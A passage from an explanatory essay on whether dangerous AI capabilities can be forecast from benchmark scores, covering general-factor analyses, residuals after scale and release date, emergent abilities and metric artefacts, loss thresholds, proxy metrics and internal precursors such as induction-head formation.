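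In Zhu's July 2026 data, the first component still explains 79.4% of the variance, so the general factor has not collapsed. If it is weakening slowly, general scores will become worse predictors of individual skills, including dangerous ones.

### How unrelated are the benchmarks?

A rise across many benchmarks is evidence of broad improvement only if the benchmarks test different things. Nine of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used come from a single multiple-choice exam, MMLU. Three of those nine (ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous knowledge) correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. The researchers also dropped some questions that did not correlate positively with the other questions in the same test. This is a normal way to make a test more reliable, but more reliable tests also correlate more strongly with each other. None of the 12 tested spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac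 accept that the similarity of their tests may have inflated the general factor.

A benchmark's name and category are a poor guide to what it measures. The ADeLe Team rates each test question by how much it demands of 18 predefined abilities. The team used this method to check whether 14 benchmarks measured what their designers said they did. SciBench scored highest for validity, at 40%, and nine benchmarks scored zero. So two benchmarks with different labels may well test the same reading and reasoning skills.

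*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) examined 12 benchmarks meant to measure understanding of the physical world. The first component explained 55.2% of the variance in scores, and it ranked models in nearly the same order as general vision-and-language benchmarks did (rank correlation 0.95). The audit attributes roughly half of the agreement between the physical benchmarks to general capability.

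A narrow set of tests can also produce a strong first factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers only creativity, in six domains, yet its first factor explained 81.5% of the variance across 83 models, as much as the supposedly general factors do. It still explained 76.8% after the researchers controlled for a measure of abstract reasoning. A large percentage therefore can't show by itself that a factor is general.

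Scores on different benchmarks may also be related because of how models are trained. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that companies optimise for well-known benchmarks. Test questions can also leak into the training text. Kearns (2026) discusses how models can then reach unrealistic scores by memorising answers, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. If one large collection of web pages contains questions from many benchmarks, training on it could raise scores on all of them.

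How benchmarks are selected adds a subtler bias. Researchers want tests that current models fail, so a new benchmark usually starts with low scores. If later models improve on it, people keep running it and it gathers enough scores for a factor analysis. If later models do no better, or do worse, it probably gets less attention and may never reach the threshold for inclusion, which was 60 models in Zhu's study. On the benchmarks that remain, old models score low and new models score high, so the scores would correlate even if the skills behind them were unrelated.

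Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks, which suggests that general capability extends beyond the usual tests. But scores on one of the three, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to put much weight on either correlation, but the puzzles show that the result can change a lot with the choice of test.

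### Abilities that no model has yet

The ADeLe Team has a more basic objection to factor analysis of AI models. The method works fairly well with people, because human abilities have a stable structure and psychologists spent decades assembling a wide range of tests. AI models change every few months, and their tests cover a narrower range of abilities. The resulting factors depend on which models and benchmarks are included, and the team attributes the conflicting counts of one, two and three factors to this. The team is promoting its own method, but the objection holds regardless. *BenchScope* (2026), which proposes a way of counting a benchmark's independent dimensions, likewise recommends recalculating the count as models change.

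Factor analysis only detects abilities on which models differ. If every model in the sample has an ability, or none does, that ability explains none of the differences in their scores, so no factor for it will appear.

Factor analysis cannot include a test on which every model gets the same score, which is a serious problem for forecasting dangerous capabilities. Suppose 96 models all score zero on a test of breaking into hardened systems without help. Because the scores do not vary, the formula for the test's correlation with any other benchmark would divide by zero, and the researcher has to leave the test out. If the next model scores 30%, the correlation exists but depends entirely on that one model. Researchers can measure how strongly the dangerous ability goes with general capability only once several models have it to different degrees, and by then the warning would be late.

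Easier versions of the test would help, since existing models would score differently on them. But the forecaster would then have to assume that scores on the hard version depend on general capability in the same way as scores on the easier ones, which the factor analysis can't confirm.

### What a strong factor implies about the future

Factor analysis doesn't use the order in which models appeared, so rearranging the models in a table of benchmark scores would leave every correlation and factor unchanged. Even a very strong general factor therefore can't show that general scores rise before a dangerous ability arrives.

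The successful predictions in this literature relied on data that would not have been available in advance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested their method on 27 newly released models, fitting it only to data from before each release, and reached a median error of 4.8 points. But they also gave the method five of the new model's own scores, so it could predict the remaining scores only after that model existed. Ho and colleagues found that their index explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). They split the models at random, using 60% for fitting and 40% for testing, so later models helped to predict earlier ones.

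These predictions are still useful for estimating what a model can already do. If a company publishes only a handful of scores, outsiders can estimate how the model would do on other tests and decide which ones to run first.

The general factor also reduces the weight that a broad improvement deserves. *BenchScope* counts independent dimensions by squaring the sum of the eigenvalues and dividing by the sum of their squares. For 12 benchmarks where every pair correlates at 0.79, the result is about 1.5. A new model's improvement over its predecessor on all 12 is therefore closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to 12.

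However, that figure comes from correlations between score levels, which can be high even when the changes in scores from one release to the next are unrelated. If those changes are unrelated, a joint above-trend jump is rarer than the strength of the general factor suggests.

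## What remains of the correlation once scale and release date are removed

Newer and larger models score higher on almost everything, and that alone makes scores on almost any two benchmarks correlate. A forecaster needs to know whether scores also correlate among models of the same age and size, because a joint above-trend jump means that a model scores higher on several benchmarks than its age or size would predict.

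### Two rising series

The statistician Udny Yule drew attention in 1926 to the way that unconnected series can correlate over time. Suppose developers release models steadily over four years, and scores on two benchmarks each rise by 10 points a year. Each score also has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the errors on the two benchmarks are independent. The trend spreads the scores evenly over 40 points, which gives a variance of 40² / 12 = 133. The errors add 5² = 25. The benchmarks share only the trend, so their correlation is

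133 / (133 + 25) = 0.84

After subtracting the trend from both sets of scores, the correlation between the residuals is zero.

The correlation of 0.84 depends heavily on how many years of releases are included. With the same trend and errors, one year of releases would give 0.25 and eight years would give 0.96. This is why Epoch AI warns about wide ranges of release dates.

A high raw correlation also makes it hard to tell whether two benchmarks are linked beyond the effects of scale and release date. If the errors in the example correlated at 0.5, a release that beat its trend on one benchmark would tend to beat it on the other. The forecaster is looking for this pattern, but it would raise the raw correlation only from 0.84 to 0.92.

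### Computing a residual from a scaling law

A scaling law predicts a model's performance from its size or from the computing power used to train it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted one to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and left out models that reason at length before answering. Their equation is

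ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + residual

Here *y* is the score corrected for guessing, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. The period term covers progress that all developers share, and the developer term covers one company's lasting advantage. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from.

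If the equation predicts 50% for a model that scores 60%, the predicted log-odds are 0 and the actual log-odds are 0.41, so the residual is 0.41. Dividing by 0.79 gives 0.51, and 10^0.51 is about 3.3. The model did as well as the equation predicts for a model with 3.3 times as much compute.

A residual of that size is not unusual. In the full sample, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores and the residual accounted for 47%. Among major developers' models, compute efficiency at the 90th percentile was 41 times that at the 10th, even after controlling for developer and period.

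The residual also depends on whether the expected score is an average or a higher standard. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examines what score a developer could attain from a given compute budget after further training. A well-made model could beat the average for its compute and still fall short of that attainable score.

### Why a model might beat its expected score

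Better algorithms or training data are the most obvious explanation for the remaining correlation. Mertens and colleagues estimate that, over their sample, progress shared across the field was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. A new method that only one model uses would appear in that model's residual, and if it helped with learning in general, it would probably raise scores on many benchmarks.

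Undisclosed compute can also look like a joint jump across benchmarks. For large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates of parameters and training data. If a developer used three times the estimated compute, a model expected to score 50% would seem to beat that by about 9 points. The same underestimate would lower the expected score on every benchmark.

The compute a model uses while answering also affects how its scores relate. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) predicted science scores from coding scores for 34 models. Moving GPT-5.4 to a higher compute setting raised its science residual (its actual score minus the predicted one) by 7.8 points, with no change to the model itself.

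Targeted training is hard to rule out. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt compared 56 models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) and found that those trained after November 2023 beat older ones with equal compute by 7 points on MMLU, a knowledge test, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they gave every model the same additional training on similar tasks, the gap disappeared. The older models gained far more from this training, which suggests that the newer ones had already received something similar.

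Memorised answers probably don't explain the MMLU gap. On the ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks, newer models had no apparent advantage when scored on the probability they assigned to each possible answer. The advantage appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Practice with one format can therefore produce positive residuals on several benchmarks with different subjects, so a broad jump is stronger evidence when the tests also differ in format.

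Leaked test questions can also produce positive residuals, though usually only on the benchmarks that leaked.

A jump in benchmark scores can still warn of danger when extra compute caused it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly argues that the speed of progress could justify more safety measures, whatever its cause. The residual left after removing the effect of compute can even fall while scores rise. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the top MMLU-Pro score in Mertens and colleagues' data rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute contributed 2.9, while the residual fell by 1.3, so anyone watching only the residual would have thought the most capable model had got worse. The residual left after removing the effect of release date is the better warning sign, because it still includes the effect of an unusually large training run.

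### Removing parameter count

Kearns measured how much co-movement remains after removing scale, using 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of parameter count, starting at the score expected from guessing, and subtracted it from the scores. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. Most of the co-movement remained, so models that did well for their size on one task still tended to do well for their size on others.

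The remaining 0.48 probably overstates how much the tasks have in common. Parameter count explained at most 52% of the variation on any task, and only 12% on one, and it doesn't reflect the amount of training data. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.5 times as much compute as training one of the same size on 2 trillion, but Kearns' method would treat the two as equal in scale. All 19 tasks are multiple-choice, so practice with the format could raise scores on all of them together. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, since Mertens and colleagues traced 770 entries on the same leaderboard to just 211 original models.

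Kearns also added parameter count to a factor analysis, producing what the thesis calls a structured capabilities model. In this model, parameter count influences five hidden abilities, which determine the task scores, with a separate error for each task. An ordinary factor analysis leaves out parameter count, while a simple scaling law uses it to predict scores without any hidden abilities.

In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. In the structured model, which controls for parameter count and converts the scores to log-odds, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. When Kearns converted the scores without including parameter count, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The conversion seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and controlling for size made hardly any further difference,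 although Kearns concludes that the factor was a proxy for scale.

The three factors began to rise at different model sizes. Simple counting and parsing improved in relatively small models, tasks such as detecting sarcasm in larger ones, and keeping track of several steps mostly in the largest. This order would give advance notice of a dangerous skill only if developers built the larger models later and the skill's place in the order were known.

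Kearns then tested whether the structured model could predict scores outside the range it was fitted to. For each task, Kearns estimated every AI model's abilities from the other 18 tasks, fitted the relationship between those abilities and the lowest 80% of scores on the task, and used that relationship to predict the top 20%.

| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
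| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). One task, Temporal Sequences, accounted for about 70% of the total advantage. The gap between parameter count alone and the two methods that use other scores is larger, which suggests that a strong model's results on other tasks carry a lot of information beyond its size. But both methods used the strong models' own results on those other tasks, so the test does not show that anyone could predict a future model's abilities.

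### Removing release date

Developers of the most advanced models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu controlled for release date instead. For the 96 entries with scores on all 12 benchmarks, Zhu fitted a straight line of score against release date for each benchmark, subtracted it, and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals.

Before the adjustment, the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. (Zhu extracted three because a single factor would account for 100% by definition.) After the adjustment, the first factor's share was 59.6%. This fall of 14.9 percentage points was just below the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance for a date effect.

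Missing the threshold by a tenth of a point means very little, because the 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points. The data are compatible with no effect and with one twice as large as the threshold. With only one row for each underlying model, the fall was 24.1 points. The threshold came from a misreading of Kearns that attributed the drop from 72% to 41% to removing scale. Zhu acknowledges the mistake but kept the threshold because changing it after seeing the result would have been worse.

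Parallel analysis still kept one factor after the date adjustment, so scores continue to move together among models of similar age. The average correlation between Zhu's benchmarks was 0.79. As a rough estimate, if date explained half of the variance in each benchmark, the correlation between the residuals would be (0.79 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.58. That is fairly close to Kearns' 0.48, even though the two studies used different models, tests and adjustments.

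Adjusting for release date can remove too much. Later models have better data, algorithms and training, so some of what Zhu subtracted was real progress. If every developer adopted a powerful new method in the same few months, the adjustment would remove part of the resulting jump along with the trend.

Subtracting a straight-line trend can also remove too little of the effect of release date, because the line fits badly when progress speeds up. Suppose the two unconnected benchmarks from the earlier example gained 10 points a year for two years and 20 points a year for the next two. On both benchmarks, residuals from a straight line would be high at both ends and low in the middle. They would correlate at 0.25 even though nothing links the benchmarks. Zhu did not run the analysis with a curved trend.

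How surprising a model's score looks can depend on when the trend is fitted. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without extended reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, and o3 scored 147.1 seven months later. Starting from o1-mini's score, o3 was 6.9 points above the slower trend but only 2.1 above the faster one. A forecaster in April 2025 had little data from which to estimate the faster trend, so o3's score could reasonably have seemed much more surprising then than it does to someone who fits the trend today.

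Missing scores also make the residual correlations harder to analyze. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) combines scores from a wider set of models, but the benchmarks covered such different models that the table of residual correlations was too sparse for a factor analysis. The data were not enough to determine whether capability has one dimension or several.

### Measuring the breadth of a jump

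A usable measure of breadth needs two numbers, one for the size of the jump and one for its spread. For each benchmark, the forecaster calculates a standardised residual:

z = (actual score − expected score) / typical error

The expected score and the typical error (the standard deviation of past residuals) should come only from earlier releases. The forecaster then averages *z* within each domain, so that a domain with ten benchmarks doesn't get ten times the weight of a domain with one. The mean of the domain averages gives the size of the jump, and the share of domains with a positive average gives its breadth.

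The table compares two imaginary releases, with standardised residuals in brackets.

| Domain | Expected score | Typical error | Broad release | Narrow release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 5 | 64 (+0.8) | 59 (−0.2) |
| Coding | 50 | 4 | 54 (+1.0) | 72 (+5.5) |
| Science | 70 | 5 | 76 (+1.2) | 69 (−0.2) |
| Computer use | 40 | 10 | 48 (+0.8) | 37 (−0.3) |
| Long documents | 55 | 5 | 61 (+1.2) | 56 (+0.2) |
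| Mean residual | | | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Domains above trend | | | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Both releases beat their expected scores by the same average amount. The broad gains of one probably reflect a general improvement, or perhaps more compute than the forecaster knew about. Specialised coding training or leaked questions would more naturally explain the narrow gains of the other.

The more strongly the residuals remain correlated, the less surprising the broad release is. If residuals in the five domains were independent and normally distributed, an ordinary release would have a mean residual of +1.0 or more about 1% of the time, and would beat its trend in all five domains 3% of the time. If they correlated at 0.5, close to Kearns' figure, these chances would be 10% and 17%, so about five in 30 ordinary releases would beat the trend in every domain. Beating the trend in every domain is therefore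 a poor warning sign on its own, and would not be especially rare even in combination with a mean residual of +1.0 or more.

The typical error is also uncertain on new benchmarks. With six past releases, its estimate has a standard error of roughly 30%, so a residual of +1.0 could easily be +0.8 or +1.4. Ordinary variation can also look like specialisation. Amin classed Claude Sonnet 4.6 as strongly coding-focused because its science score was 13.1 points below what its coding score predicted, but that gap was within the 95% prediction interval, which extended 16.2 points in either direction.

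A narrow jump can be at least as dangerous as a broad one. The narrow release in the table gained 22 points in coding, the domain closest to cyberattack, so a forecaster who looked only at breadth would worry about the wrong model. The individual residuals therefore have to appear next to the two summary numbers.

### Whether joint jumps come first

Kearns and Zhu each compared models with one another and found that scores stay correlated after an adjustment for size or date. Neither study recorded when a new ability appeared or whether a joint jump in scores came before it. Zhu had release dates but did not use them to test whether one kind of improvement came before another. No published study appears to have tested whether joint positive residuals (scores above what size or date predicts, on several benchmarks at once) precede new abilities, dangerous or otherwise.

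*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using past experiments on how much AI helps people cause harm to train a statistical model that would estimate the result for a new AI system from its benchmark scores. Developers could then reserve slow human trials for spot checks and worrying estimates. The paper also calls for a search for leading indicators. It notes that the benchmarks that best predict biological risk may differ from those that best predict cyber risk, which is a reason not to reduce everything to one measure of breadth.

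Such a method would save testing time, but it would give no lead time because it would need the new system's own scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers cannot yet tell whether new prediction methods will make it easier to forecast abilities that appear suddenly.

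## Experiments on abilities that appear suddenly

Extrapolating benchmark scores works only if an ability develops gradually enough for its early stages to be visible. In 2022, researchers began collecting cases where extrapolation seemed to fail. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) noted that a language model's loss falls very predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction of text in general. Arithmetic improved less smoothly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%.

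Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's performance on one task to predicting the weather on one day, which is harder than predicting it for a season. A sudden gain on one task barely changes the overall loss, as in the skill quantization model. They warn that harmful abilities might also appear suddenly.

### Jumps that depend on the metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. One of its examples is Word in Context, a test of word meaning on which even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers thought the network's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a broadly similar design and about eight times the training compute, so the lack of progress up to GPT-3 was a poor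 guide to how later models would perform.

Several abilities in their list first appear in the same model. The largest GPT-3 was the first in its family to add four- and five-digit numbers, do clearly better than chance on MMLU, and handle directions in a grid described in text. However, the next largest model had used about a thirteenth of the compute, so the three abilities could have appeared at very different levels of compute within that gap. Public releases today pose the same problem, since everything a developer's models learned between two releases seems to appear at once.

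Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task requires an answer of L tokens, and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance of a completely correct answer is

accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of 10 tokens, steady progress on each token looks like this:

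| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 10 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one at each step, while the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even more sudden, because weak models often score exactly zero on it.

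Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the abilities that an earlier review had labelled emergent appeared under two metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only when the right option has the highest probability. The researchers also made small image classifiers that improved smoothly seem to gain an ability suddenly, by counting a success only when every image in a set was classified correctly.

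Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, suggested that the result might be a reason to stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The paper is more careful and states that it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. Its experiments covered arithmetic, published BIG-Bench results and small vision networks, but none used small models to forecast when a larger one would succeed.

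### When only complete success counts

For a dangerous ability, the harsh metric is often the right one. An exploit with nine correct steps and one wrong one fails, and a laboratory protocol with one bad step may produce nothing. More generally, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the outcomes that matter for policy may be all or nothing. In that case, the jump in the table's last column would be a real jump in danger, even if the middle column changes smoothly.

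A forecaster could still use the middle column to see the jump coming, because per-token accuracy rises from 50% to 70% while complete success is at most 3%. (The arithmetic is the same as in the conjunction model, with tokens in place of skills.) So if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, sudden abilities are more predictable than they look, provided that someone scores the particular task finely enough. Their argument gives no reason to expect a warning from other benchmarks.

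A smooth measure may also be hard to find. Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that jumps occur on classification tasks, where the lack of partial credit for long answers can't explain them. Snell and colleagues still saw a jump on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that jumps also persist under a different metric on other tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation.

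Some smooth metrics can improve even when a model has not become better at the task. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises this objection to the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth. On a four-option test with the correct answers evenly distributed, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model looks twice as good, though neither uses the question. A smooth early improvement of this kind would not indicate that the ability was about to appear.

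Sudden gains can also come from a better way of using a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance rose sharply once people prompted models to work step by step. Wei and colleagues report that this kind of prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. A model can therefore gain an ability months after its release, when somebody finds the right technique, and forecasters would have no new release to examine.

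### Thresholds in loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* proposed plotting abilities against a model's pretraining loss instead of its size. Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the earlier paper's conclusion that abilities appear when the loss falls to a tipping point, and that this point remains even with continuous metrics.

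Snell and colleagues found something similar in OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Checkpoints with the same loss had similar scores on MMLU and on the GSM8K math problems, regardless of model size. A small model trained for a long time and a larger one trained briefly both began to improve at about the same loss.

Knowing that a threshold exists doesn't help much if no model has reached it. Snell and colleagues therefore tried to locate it from below. They describe performance on a task as

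performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where *L* is the model's loss, *B* is roughly the score from guessing, *A* is how fast the score rises, and *E* is the loss at which it starts to rise. Their main finding is that fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task, makes weaker models succeed and so moves *E* to a higher loss. More examples move it further. They fine-tuned early checkpoints on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the way *E* moved, and extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

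With made-up numbers, suppose *E* is 2.4 after fine-tuning on 4,000 examples, 2.3 after 1,000 and 2.2 after 250. Each fourfold cut in data lowers it by 0.1. Three more cuts bring the number of examples to about four and *E* to 1.9, so a model given four examples in its prompt should begin to succeed when its loss reaches 1.9. (The real curve has an extra parameter and need not be so regular.)

On four standard benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss. In the best cases, the method worked from models with a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. That would give at most a year's notice to a developer whose largest training run quadruples every year. The tests used abilities that larger open models already had, so the researchers knew there was a threshold to find. The method also predicts only where scores begin to rise, and doesn't predict when a model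 becomes good enough to be dangerous.

Applying this method to cyberattacks would mean fine-tuning small models on exploits, a few hundred examples at a time. A developer could do this. The method does not use unrelated benchmarks, and it would give a far more specific warning than a rise in their scores.

### Following an expert's solution

A forecaster could also look for progress that a pass-or-fail score misses. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models a solution written by an expert, usually a stronger model, and recorded how well they predicted each token of it. A model that can't solve a problem may still rank the expert's next token highly. They calculated 80 such measures. One was how often the expert's token was among the model's top five guesses, with extra weight on rare tokens.

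They used the measures to rank 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. A combination of the measures fitted on four benchmarks predicted the models' ranking on the other two with an average rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. This is a problem for a simple loss threshold. Loss may order the checkpoints of one family well, but it seems to be a poor guide to the relative abilities of models from families trained differently.

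Patel and colleagues also forecast the progress of a single 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, during training. They used its first 80,000 steps to predict its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps. Forecasts from the proxies had an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for those from loss and 5.5 for those from compute. The proxies did best on only five of the ten benchmarks. On ARC Easy, the forecast from loss was off by 0.1 points and the forecast from the proxy by 4.9.

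Nobody has shown that this works for dangerous abilities. Patel and colleagues did not test long tasks with tools, which make up most of a real intrusion, and they chose the best measures using scores on other benchmarks. But security experts could write out a successful attack, and a developer could check how closely each new checkpoint follows it long before any checkpoint can produce a successful attack itself.

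### The same recipe with different luck

All these methods assume that the training recipe determines the appearance of an ability. Two sets of experiments with repeated training runs suggest that chance plays a large part, at least in small models. The runs differ only in their seed, the random number that sets a network's starting values and, in many experiments, the order of its data.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on addition problems of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds at each network size. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Anyone who trained only one network at each size could see a sudden jump or a smooth climb, depending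 on the seed. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

They did a similar experiment with Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. They reset part of the 0.5-billion-parameter version to different random values 80 times, and trained each copy on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some copies never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and scored near zero, while the rest did at least as well as random guessing. All 80 copies had similar training loss, so two models can match on a general measure and still differ greatly on a specific skill, though here the skill was mostly answering in the right format. Every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter version learned the format.

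*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a network when it gains an ability. The study used Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. The tasks were simple, such as finishing the repetition of a sequence the model had just seen, or working out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something.

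On the repetition task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, and the rest did so at widely different points in training. All ten models succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models succeeded sooner on average. In a typical run, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Harsh scoring can't explain the jump, because probability is a continuous measure.

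The leap coincided with a change in the network's attention heads, which pass information between positions in a text. Each head uses a set of weights to determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one. Before the leap, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one of them linked each token to the token just before it, and another picked out the token to copy.

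Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether the attention patterns caused the ability. They took the last checkpoint without the ability and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those from the next checkpoint, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This recovered most of the missing performance, so one checkpoint before the ability appeared, the network mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

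The researchers studied this bottleneck more closely in artificial tasks, where they knew the correct pattern. In one, a network had to compute each output bit from 3 of 16 input bits. It learned in jumps, and networks trained from different random seeds learned the pieces in different orders. When the researchers nudged the network's attention towards the correct bits, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. In a second task with a simple local rule, networks learned smoothly on short inputs, but on longer ones they plateaued for a long time and then improved suddenly. With the longest inputs, they made no progress in 10,000 steps. The relevant positions were harder to find in longer inputs, although the rule was the same.

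### A precursor inside the network

If an ability depends on several attention patterns, one of them may form early enough to serve as a warning. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested this for induction, the ability to continue a sequence by finding an earlier copy of it. After "A B … A", a model with this ability predicts "B". Earlier research had found that a previous-token head, which links each token to the one before, forms first. Howe registered predictions and criteria for failure in a public code repository before running the experiments.

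The main experiment used 30 two-layer networks, trained on an artificial language with the same recipe but different seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe's rule raised an alarm when the previous-token score passed 0.10, a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of the training steps up to that point. Networks with earlier alarms also gained the ability earlier (rank correlation 0.977).

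A rule based on training loss, with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, had exactly the same rank correlation as the rule based on the previous-token head. But its median lead was only 50 steps, so it triggered at about the time of the jump, while the previous-token head gave earlier warning. Howe had planned to compare the two rules by correlation alone and reports that choice as a failed prediction. The slow rise in copying scores before the jump did not help predict when the jump would happen (a correlation of −0.03).

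Howe kept the rule fixed and tested it on ten wider networks and ten trained on a different language. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten of the wider networks and in nine of the others. To count false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not acquire induction, because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The rule raised no alarms for these networks.

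Howe then tried to break the rule with a new language in which attending to the previous token was useful whether or not induction followed. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten networks that could not learn induction. Requiring an early rise in copying at the same time as the precursor removed these false alarms and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps, but neither signal was reliable alone. Monitoring a dangerous ability through only one of its components is therefore risky, because most such components also have ordinary uses.

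The 975-step lead also applied only to one training setup. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, made the lead 2.27 times as long. The alarm's timing was steadier as a share of the time to onset, at 84% across 80 runs, and a rule based on that ratio passed a further test on five new networks. If the rule held for a large model that gained an ability on day 60 of training, the alarm would come about nine days earlier.

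The evidence from language models that other groups trained is thinner. In Pythia, the precursor was well developed after 1.07 billion tokens, when induction was nearly absent, and induction had appeared by the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion. The precursor also came first in two generations of OLMo, the open models from the research institute AllenAI. In the first, the precursor was present at 8 billion tokens and the ability passed Howe's threshold at 12 billion. In OLMo-2, the corresponding checkpoints were at 1 billion and 21 billion, so the lead could have been anything up to 20 billion tokens. In Pythia, the precursor came earlier and loss gave more warning than Howe had predicted.

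### Do abilities arrive together?

If each ability appears once a model's loss falls below some threshold, abilities with similar thresholds should appear together. A model whose loss fell unusually far would cross several thresholds at once, its scores would jump on many benchmarks, and a dangerous ability could well be among the gains or appear with a slightly lower loss. If each ability instead depends on its own circuit (a set of components that work together), and chance affects when that circuit forms, abilities should appear at different times.

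Suppose an ability has a 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of forming at four successive model sizes, and a developer trains one model of each size. The ability would first appear in the second model 27% of the time, in the third 38% and in the fourth 23%. Two abilities that have these same odds but form independently would first appear in the same model only about 28% of the time, whereas they would always do so if both formed at the same fixed size threshold.

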